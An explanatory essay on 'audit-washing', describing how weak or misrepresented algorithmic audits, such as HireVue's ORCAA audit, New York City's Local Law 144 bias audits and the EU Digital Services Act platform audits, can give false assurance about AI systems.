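# AI Audit-Washing: How Weak Audits Can Legitimize Unaccountable AI Systems

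## The 2022 argument: how a weak audit gives false assurance

Audit-washing is the use of an inadequate audit to make an AI system, or the company behind it, look vetted when it is not. The term follows "greenwashing" and "ethics washing", in which companies take cosmetic steps to gain a reputation for sustainability or ethical conduct. Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, and Julia Tréhu of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, set out the idea at length in the fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argued that a weak or vague audit can do harm by giving a system credibility it has not earned. At the time, legislators in Europe and North America were writing audits into law and consultancies were starting to sell them, but nobody had settled what such an audit had to contain.

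### Algorithmic audits and auditors

An algorithmic audit (or AI audit) evaluates an AI or other automated system against stated expectations, to help hold someone accountable for how the system behaves. An audit involves more than testing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as comparing a product's real behaviour with clearly articulated expectations, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of forensic DNA software, adds that a thorough performance analysis is not enough. In one well-known case, the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Its reporters found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants.

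*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff do the work. They have the best access, but the public rarely learns what they found. A contractor hired by the company conducts a second-party audit, however independent its staff may be. A third-party audit comes from someone with no contract with the company, such as a journalist or an academic. Usage varies, though. Raji and colleagues count an independent body that a company engages specifically for an audit as a third party, and they note that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally considered audits. This confusion matters because the label has commercial value. The candidate-screening software company pymetrics funded a study that several of its employees co-wrote, then marketed it as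 a "third-party audit." Many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

Lawmakers turned to audits because other ways of examining these systems had disappointed them. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) recounted that journalists and researchers had been writing for more than a decade about algorithms that helped decide who went to jail or got a loan, yet companies still kept most of those algorithms from public view. Forcing companies to publish their code would help less than it seems, because a machine-learning model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, and a reader of the code cannot tell how the model will treat a particular applicant. An audit avoids this problem by having an examiner investigate the system on everyone else's behalf. Audits also met less resistance than the alternatives. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation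 critical of the technology industry, observes that companies object less to inspection and documentation duties than to outright bans. By late 2022 the European Union had adopted audit duties for very large online platforms in its Digital Services Act, New York City had passed an audit law for hiring software, and the US Congress had several bills before it.

The profession that was to carry out these duties barely existed. Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. Of the 152 who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. The survey team asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process; seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of AI Now, told the interviewers that AI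 auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The sample was small and mostly American, but these figures suggest that a customer who heard in 2022 that a product had passed an audit had learned little about it.

### The paper and the word

Goodman and Tréhu first circulated their paper in September 2022 on SSRN, a repository for working papers, as *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*. The German Marshall Fund version followed in November. In 2023 the Santa Clara High Technology Law Journal published the work under the title *Algorithmic Auditing*, without the word "washing".

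*AI System Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), credits Goodman and Tréhu with coining the term "audit-washing". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the report, the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), names Goodman as its principal author. The idea had already appeared in 2021. Jaursch (2021), in *Why The EU Needs To Get Audits For Tech Companies Right*, warned that audits risked being "a fig leaf for tech companies" and made several of the points that Goodman and Tréhu would make, without using the word. Sloane (2021), in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, wrote that audits which sound rigorous can turn out to be "toothless reputation polishers". Goodman and Tréhu cite both, and they cite Sloane's article at the sentence where they apply "audit-washing" to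 companies that advertise an audit as independent when it is not entirely so. The word may well have appeared in print earlier. The 2022 paper added a connection between the worry and a list of things that an audit rule has to specify.

Later writers do not all mean the same thing by audit-washing. The policy group interface defines it as platforms exploiting audits to legitimise their practices and neglect responsibility, which implies intent. Goodman and Tréhu's version is mostly about effect, with an inadequate audit giving false assurance whether or not anyone planned it. This broader version is easier to test, because outsiders can seldom prove what a company intended, but they can compare what an auditor checked with what the company told people about the audit.

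### How the assurance becomes false

The argument begins with an outsider, such as a job applicant or a regulator, who cannot inspect the system and must rely on an auditor. The auditor's verdict is only as reliable as the criteria used to reach it. If the criteria are vague, or the company picked them itself, passing is easy. The outsider still hears that the system passed an audit, just as they would after a rigorous one, so the company gets the credit without doing the work a rigorous audit would require.

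The harm follows when people who might have asked questions assume that someone has answered them and turn their scrutiny elsewhere. Goodman and Tréhu speak of a "permission structure" around poorly designed AI. On this account, a bad audit can leave the public worse off than no audit, because without one people at least know that nobody has checked. Geiger et al. (2024) describe how the same mechanism affects people with complaints. When the goal is a certificate, they are expected to drop their objections once the system has it.

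This argument depends on the empirical claim that outsiders believe the audit. Goodman and Tréhu support that claim with cases and the parallel to greenwashing, but they report no experiment that showed people a product with and without an audit label, or that compared a strong audit with a weak one. The closest data in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues concern trust in auditors. Asked to name the best in the field, respondents chose people and organisations that tend to publish their methods and results, which suggests that specialists reward openness. The survey does not address whether members of the public can tell a published audit from an empty one.

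### Myanmar, Google and Facebook

Goodman and Tréhu's first example is a review of the part that Facebook (now Meta) played in the genocide in Myanmar. They present it as a case of a firm auditing itself without clear standards, and they quote a verdict that the review was a failure closer to "ethics washing" than to anything substantive. It is doubtful that Facebook audited itself. Raji and colleagues, who cite the same source, say that it engaged an outside non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to do the assessment. If so, the case shows that an outside auditor is not enough when the company commissions the work and the standards are loose. The review is also a weak example of false assurance, because the AI Now Institute reports that critics widely decried it as superficial, which suggests that a good part of its audience was not misled.

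The privacy assessments of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fit the argument much better. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor measures the company's conduct against the company's own goals, not an external standard. Goodman and Tréhu draw on work by the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who showed that doing well in these assessments has little to do with protecting privacy well. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the assessment period it had lost several court rulings, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. An official order and an outside assessor gave the result authority, even though Google had in effect set the standard it was judged by. Jaursch adds that people sometimes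 called these assessments "privacy audits", which overstated what they were. The example still leaves a gap in the argument, because none of these writers shows that a regulator or a user relied on Google's result, and the courts plainly did not.

The paper's longest example is Facebook's civil rights audit. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned it in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a lawyer. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, described the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights" and its general approach as too reactive and piecemeal. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color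 of Change called the result "a road map without a vehicle". In 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures revived the same complaints.

Goodman and Tréhu conclude that a risk of audit-washing remains in such a case. But whom did this audit falsely assure? The headlines were hostile, the groups that had asked for the audit were sceptical, and anyone who opened the report found a list of failings. It could be said that the commission itself bought Facebook two years of seeming to cooperate. The journalist Casey Newton made a related complaint, that Facebook could carry out every recommendation and one man would still decide what 1.73 billion people a day could post. The auditors also looked only at the United States, when the company's record elsewhere was under heavy criticism. These are fair points about scope. Still, the main failure seems to be that nothing obliged Facebook to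 act on what its auditors had found. Goodman and Tréhu grant that the auditors were independent and critical, and they fault the lack of any mechanism to enforce change. (They also concede that the audit was not explicitly about algorithms.)

False assurance and ignored findings need different remedies. Tighter criteria would have changed Google's clean result, but the company could still have shelved a damning report. Ignored findings are common. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that companies did not make, and 65% said they needed but lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time.

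### The four questions

Goodman and Tréhu's remedy is to make every audit rule answer four questions.

The question of *who* audits covers the auditor's qualifications, independence and access to data. A company's own staff can intervene before a product is released, but their audit alone cannot create public accountability, and the company can use it to support claims that nobody else can verify. Hiring an auditor can raise problems of independence and secrecy, as it did for the hiring-software company HireVue.

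The subject of an audit is not obvious, because an auditor might look at the code, the training data, the model's outputs, or the people who set the model's objectives and can override it. Timing also matters, because an early audit helps developers catch mistakes, while one after release can check whether the product does what its maker promised. A system that passes in the laboratory may still fail in use.

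*Why* covers the norm the audit serves, which may be a narrow legal duty or a broad ethical commitment, and the costs of checking it. *How* covers the method and the standard for passing. Goodman and Tréhu want standards to rest on consensus or, where there is none, on a clear written statement. They consider standards proposed by the auditors themselves a poor fallback.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that the practitioners they surveyed split almost evenly, 47% to 53%, between a law that defines what an AI audit entails and one that gives only guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that a bare requirement for "audits" would attract a rush of disingenuous businesses to supply them. Cathy O'Neil, who runs another auditing firm, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. Both fears are about audit-washing, and a precise rule would reduce the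 first risk but increase the second. Goodman and Tréhu acknowledge the second risk, noting that a measurable standard can limit what companies attempt.

They apply the questions to two cases that come out better than Facebook's.

| Question | Dutch audit of government algorithms (2022) | Washington, DC bill (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The Netherlands Court of Audit, with at least two auditors per agency | The business itself, in consultation with qualified third parties |
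| What | Nine algorithms in use, including what officials do with the output | Inputs, model and outputs, but apparently not the people involved |
| Why | To check whether central government uses algorithms responsibly | To enforce existing civil rights law |
| How | A published framework, with interviews, documents and observation | The business chooses its own method |

The Dutch audit followed a scandal in which a government algorithm for detecting benefits fraud wrongly penalised thousands of families. The Court of Audit chose nine systems with a high impact on citizens and a high risk of misuse, and judged them on governance, data and model quality, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Only three passed, which is good evidence that a pass meant something. Google's assessment offered no such evidence. Goodman and Tréhu nonetheless call the "how" unclear, which is odd because anyone can download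 the framework. They seem to mean that countries share no common standard, which makes the results hard to compare. Their stronger reservation is that a state body examining state agencies gets a degree of access that private companies might well refuse.

The Washington bill, the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, would make businesses audit themselves every year for discrimination in decisions such as those about credit, jobs and housing. They would keep records of each decision for five years, plan how to reduce the risks they found, and report to the city's attorney general. Goodman and Tréhu normally distrust self-audits, but they think one might be sufficient here because the legal test, disparate impact, is well established. It asks whether a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. They are probably right to be cautious, because the bill leaves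 the audit method open and the only check depends on the attorney general having the staff to assess it. The reports would not be public, at least at first. The settled legal standard also leaves room for argument about measurement, since, as they point out elsewhere in the paper, scholars have many ways of measuring whether a system works worse for one group than for another.

None of the four questions is specifically about what follows a failed audit. Goodman and Tréhu say there must be a structure for imposing consequences, but they put this under "why", where a drafter could easily miss it. Jaursch had made consequences a separate requirement, with fines and compulsory changes in business practice, and Raji and colleagues treat action after the audit as one of five basic features of any audit system. After the Facebook case, consequences seem to need a fifth question.

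### The comparison with financial auditing

The four questions are modelled on the audit of company accounts. English law first required such audits in the mid-nineteenth century to protect shareholders from dishonest directors, but auditors then had no uniform standards, set training or organised profession. American accountants began to regulate themselves around 1900. Independent auditing became standard in US financial markets only after the crash of 1929, when Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 requiring public companies to publish audited accounts. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a private non-profit body to oversee audit procedures, and the crash of 2008 led to further rules.

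Two features of this system, common standards and liability, affect the risk of false assurance. The US securities regulator recognises the accounting rules of an independent board, so auditors cannot invent their own test. An auditor who misses a misstatement, or knowingly helps a fraud, may have to answer to regulators and third parties, which gives the auditor a reason to care whether outsiders are right to believe the report. Liability works badly without standards, however. Goodman and Tréhu warn that auditors who are unsure what counts as adequate work could become so cautious that their services are useless. In their SSRN abstract, they call the expectation that algorithmic audits will work like established financial ones "fanciful at this stage".

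*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) goes further, arguing that AI auditing should copy not only the standards of fields such as accounting and aviation but also the institutions that make and govern them. But most of the American reforms came after a disaster, and the audit system took most of a century to mature. Jaursch points out that auditing regimes did not stop the misconduct at the German payments company Wirecard, and that garment factories burned or collapsed, killing hundreds of workers, after "social audits" of working conditions. A mature audit system appears to reduce false assurance without eliminating it.

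### Tools that should not exist

A deeper objection applies even when the auditor is independent, the criteria are strict and the system passes honestly. Sloane argues that audits can legitimise technologies that rest on pseudoscience and so should not exist. A bias audit would find no fault with a hiring tool that scored men and women equally well, or equally badly, on a trait that has nothing to do with the job. Raji and colleagues give the similar example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method. Even if true, the claim did not address the main complaint against the company, which was how it had obtained its images of people's faces.

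The AI Now Institute uses this to argue against making audits the centre of AI policy. It argues that audits are procedural, requiring a company to inspect and document, whereas a bright-line rule would require it to stop. Companies can absorb such duties as a cost of doing business, and large technology firms have been building and promoting their own audit tools. Audits also shift work onto researchers and affected communities, who have the fewest resources. AI Now sees more value in narrow inspections by regulators looking for breaches of a clearly stated rule, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. It even lists Goodman and Tréhu's paper among its examples of the attention audits receive at the expense of other remedies.

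The main question is whether audits displace stronger measures. AI Now's evidence is mainly about what industry prefers. A vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. That shows a motive for promoting audits, but it does not show that any ban failed because an audit took its place. Raji and colleagues, moreover, credit outside investigations with moratoriums, successful lawsuits and the withdrawal of some algorithms, and AI Now calls third-party audits pivotal in rousing public opposition. The objection is therefore strongest against audits that a company buys or that a law treats as proof of compliance, and much weaker against audits by uninvited outsiders who publish findings the company would rather keep quiet.

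Goodman and Tréhu accept part of this. They write that audits may legitimise "systems that perhaps should not exist at all", and they list this among the drawbacks of auditing, along with the burden on small firms and the temptation for companies not to look for problems that an auditor might then find. They add that the benefits may well justify these drawbacks. For some systems, AI Now would decide whether they should be used at all before any audit, rather than weigh the danger against the benefits of auditing. A rule-maker could answer all four of Goodman and Tréhu's questions in full without asking whether the system should be in use.

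## Hiring software: HireVue's audit and New York City's bias audit law

Goodman and Tréhu illustrate audit-washing with HireVue, an American company that sells software for screening job applicants. Applicants answer a fixed set of interview questions on camera and may also play short psychometric games. HireVue's algorithms then score the results. Its customers included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. Jeremy Kahn (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that only about 20% of customers used the automated scoring, while the rest had people review the videos.

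HireVue's reputation needed repair because some of its models also scored applicants' facial movements. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US non-profit, complained to the FTC. EPIC's *In re HireVue* alleged that the company had falsely denied using facial recognition. HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, but removed it from older ones only at their annual reviews. The company lost little by doing so. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn that in most cases nonverbal data had contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power.

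### What the auditor examined and what HireVue announced

In April and May 2020, Cathy O'Neil's firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), did an audit for HireVue that covered one use of its software, ready-made assessments for students and other early-career applicants. The software scored these applicants on eight traits, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The top applicants went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

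ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls its audit of HireVue "an extended conversation". ORCAA's staff read HireVue's documents and asked people inside and outside the company how the software might fail them. The outsiders included a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and listed steps for HireVue to take. Engler, a data scientist at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, noted in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly test its models.

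The conversation did reveal a real problem. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little material, and an analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. A key reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. ORCAA gave no figures on whether these applicants then did any better.

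ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But it said that it had not examined custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict things like a future employee's sales, and that the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It also said that it had relied on HireVue's account of its progress on the fixes.

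When HireVue published the result in January 2021, it quoted the main finding in its press release (HireVue, 2021) but replaced "The assessments", by which ORCAA meant the ready-made ones, with "[HireVue] assessments". In the next sentence, HireVue called early-career hiring "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA had written.

Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use, and that the two firms had picked one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Jake Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, defended the narrow scope in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*. He argued that a narrow audit can go deeper, and that the remedy for too narrow a scope is to do more audits. ORCAA had also urged HireVue to choose a difficult case, and passing a hard test might well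 count for more than passing an easy one. These are reasonable defences of the audit, but they do not excuse the press release. The case was also not hard in the way that mattered most to critics, because it left out the assessments they had criticised, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. Engler made this objection in a Fast Company article that Jonathan Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*.

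ORCAA's wording probably made the exaggeration easier. It wrote in its findings that HireVue ensures "every assessment" complies with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, although ORCAA had studied only one use. It ended the report by praising HireVue for caring about fairness. O'Neil declined to comment on how HireVue had used the report.

Anyone who wanted to read the report had to accept terms first. Engler wrote that he would have quoted the relevant passages, but had been forced to agree not to share the document in any way. HireVue disputed that this was a true nondisclosure agreement. Zuloaga told TechTarget that the report might contain proprietary methods, that anyone interested could read it, and that the company did not want people to copy it or quote it "haphazardly". Journalists could freely repeat the press release's favourable summary, but the terms discouraged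 them from quoting the report's qualifications.

Kahn's column suggests that he accepted some of the exaggeration. A week after the release, he told Fortune's readers about a "third-party audit of its algorithms" that had mostly given HireVue good marks, but did not mention that ORCAA had examined only one use. (HireVue had hired ORCAA, so the audit would usually be classed as second-party.) Kahn edited the magazine's AI coverage, had interviewed two HireVue executives and suspected that public relations was part of the motive. One column is slight evidence, but it shows an informed reader passing on a broader assurance than the auditor had given. Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review, by contrast, all accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. What HireVue's customers believed is unknown.

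Computer scientists from Northeastern University had fuller access than ORCAA when they audited pymetrics, the rival whose "third-party audit" label had provoked an open letter. They had access to source code and data, examined seven models, some of them chosen at random, and kept the right to publish. Engler considered their audit much more thorough than ORCAA's. But Christo Wilson, whose team did the audit, told HR Brew in *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he had tested only whether the tool's choices were unbiased. He had not tested whether it picked people who would be good at the job, because he was not a cognitive scientist. HireVue had hired a second firm to examine that question. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which runs a certification course for AI auditors, dismissed both companies' reports as consulting because no independent standard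 governed either.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City set out to replace such voluntary arrangements with a legal duty. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city, or for remote jobs attached to an office there. CIO Dive reported that the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer must get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year and publish the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool, what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative.

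To count as independent under the city's rules, an auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not be employed by, or have a financial stake in, the employer or the vendor. The audited company may still choose and pay the auditor. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

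The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

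US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with this law and may keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination law. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news reports that instead described the law as making companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

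A threshold would have its own weaknesses. Appel pointed out that employers could aim for four-fifths and go no further, and Engler called the rule a bare-minimum check. Frida Polli, chief executive of pymetrics, noted that an employer may lawfully fall below four-fifths if it shows that the practice is job-related.

### How a published audit can mislead

An impact ratio can also hide discrimination when an auditor combines data from several employers. Suppose that two employers use the same tool:

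| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50, for women |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.29, for men |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women do badly at A and men do badly at B, but the combined figures show equality. Under the city's rules, an employer may rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Both A and B could therefore publish the ratio of 1.00, and a woman applying to A would not learn from it that women do badly there.

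A good reason for pooling is that small samples give unreliable ratios. According to ORCAA, HireVue's own testing required at least 400 people overall and 50 in each group for a sample to count as robust. Employers A and B would reach 400 only by combining their data. A better rule might allow pooling but require each employer's figures alongside the total, with a warning where the numbers are small.

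Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could locate from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Besides pooling, the researchers criticise opaque aggregation, problematic use of test data, and measures that do not match how employers use the tools. A measure based on the median, for example, can show that two groups are equally likely to score in the top half, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth could still see mostly one of them.

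Missing data can matter just as much. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 30 of them advance. If all of these applicants were women, the rate for women would be 75 of 200, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. This assumption is extreme, but an auditor who drops the 100 applicants cannot rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once they accounted for people with missing data.

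They conclude that these audits don't adequately evaluate bias, despite what employers, vendors and news reports have suggested. Their evidence for this conclusion is strong. There is weaker evidence that applicants were reassured, and quite possibly few applicants ever read an audit.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They work with BABL AI, a firm that has conducted audits under the New York law, so they have both useful experience and a commercial interest. They agree that vague rules leave auditors to improvise, so quality varies. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider checks a system against a public list of conditions drawn from a law or another standard. Each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to decide from the evidence whether the system meets it, and the system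 must meet them all to comply. They would also require auditors to have standard training and accreditation, and to disclose at least part of the result.

Under this scheme, the company can test its own software and submit the evidence, and the auditor checks the quality of that evidence. Lam and colleagues prefer this for New York, partly because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially, but they acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Engler instead wants auditors to have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and models, and not to assume that the company is acting in good faith. After the HireVue case, his caution seems justified, at least until auditors face some penalty for accepting poor evidence.

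Clear public criteria would still address many of the problems Gerchick and colleagues found. If the criteria specified how to pool data and handle missing data, an auditor could not quietly choose the more flattering method, and readers could see which method applied. But the criteria can be no stricter than the standard they are based on. Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio, so a tool that selects women at half the rate of men could meet all the law's requirements, and the employer could truthfully announce that it had complied.

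### Audits that never appeared

Researchers have found far fewer bias audits than one might expect. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched employers' websites as a job applicant might. Of the 391 employers in the published paper, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives smaller totals for the same study but similar rates, with 14 reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

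These figures do not prove that employers broke the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions. The city's rules narrow this further to cases where the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides them. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and post nothing. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt, is breaking the law or has no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

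Some employers may have no tool to audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some to avoid the software, even without enforcement. Others may have done an audit and kept it private. In the 13 distinct reports Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but forthcoming research they cite suggests that many tools fall below that level. They suspect that employers post good results and withhold bad ones, since a lawyer might advise that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. If they are right, the published audits make hiring software in general look fairer than it is, even if every figure in them is correct.

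Groves and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Auditing Work* (2024) after studying public comments on the draft rules and interviewing 16 people working in the new audit regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues, industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool and leave out characteristics such as disability and age. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let bad actors cherry-pick.

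An employer that posts no audit gives applicants no assurance about its software, so a missing audit differs from a misleading one. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers their software as an example of how a loosely worded standard undermines accountability. The resulting failure to audit creates false assurance if people hear that the city makes employers check their software and take the absence of bad news as a good sign. Better audit criteria would not help, because these employers are not audited at all. Reaching them would require a broader definition of a covered tool, or a duty to state publicly why they consider themselves exempt.

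In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, reports that the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's telephone line and that most never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

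The department had examined 32 companies and found little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so neither review could have caught an employer that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more closely and monitor the annual deadline. It declined to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to study why so few people complain. The law firm DLA Piper expects the criticism to lead to stricter enforcement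 in 2026. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

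## Audits under written rules: European platforms and forensic DNA software

Goodman and Tréhu's main remedy for audit-washing is a clear standard. HireVue's auditor had none to apply, and New York's law specifies a calculation but no passing mark. The European Union's written rules for auditing large online platforms are much fuller, as is an American standard for testing software that analyses DNA evidence.

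### How the EU audits platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Among other things, they must keep a searchable archive of advertisements, give researchers access to public data, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate or public health. Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year, at their own expense. (The 2022 paper uses the numbering of a draft, in which this was Article 28.)

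The platform also chooses the auditor. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which fills in the details of the Act, the platform must first check that the candidate is independent and competent. Goodman and Tréhu call this a third-party audit, but it is a second-party audit in the sense used so far, because the platform hires the auditor.

The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors need "reasonable assurance" for a conclusion, meaning high but not absolute confidence, and must explain why if they cannot reach that level. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform publishes the report within three months. Regulators may take the results into account.

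Goodman and Tréhu warned that auditors under the Act would merely verify that a platform had assessed its risks and that its countermeasures fitted its "own findings", so a platform that overlooked a danger could still pass. They also noted that the Act prescribed no method. The accounting firm Deloitte was already telling clients that platforms and their auditors would have to develop one.

On paper, the Commission's regulation closes much of the first gap by requiring auditors to judge whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. It narrows the second by setting minimum procedures and making auditors describe their tests and justify their samples. But auditors must base their audit criteria on information from the platform, including the "benchmarks" it uses to monitor itself. The regulation's preamble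 says that if a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". A platform with an undemanding benchmark could therefore pass, much as Google did in its privacy assessment.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, rejects that reading. He argues that the benchmarks can only supply compatible metrics, and that auditors must decide for themselves what the Act requires. This seems legally correct, since Article 37 calls for an audit of compliance with the Act. But the accounting firm EY agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied the wording of the Act into its criteria and added Facebook's definitions where it had them. Under one of these, a user has to break the rules seven times in a year to count as doing so "frequently". Holznagel finds this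 surprisingly lenient, but the report did make the number public, so outsiders can object to it.

EY was equally cautious about algorithms, and its report on YouTube gives no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the site's algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for other platforms. The regulation requires auditors to test such systems only where they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. Holznagel asks how an auditor could have no doubts about recommender systems, which choose what users see, after so many warnings from researchers, journalists and whistleblowers. A reader who saw a positive conclusion on systemic risk could easily miss the disclaimer several pages earlier.

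### What the platform audits concluded

The overall opinions look severe. *From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024) counted negative opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first round, published in late 2024. Its three authors work for KPMG, which does some of these audits. In the second round, a year later, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions out of 21. The pornography site Stripchat got a positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments.

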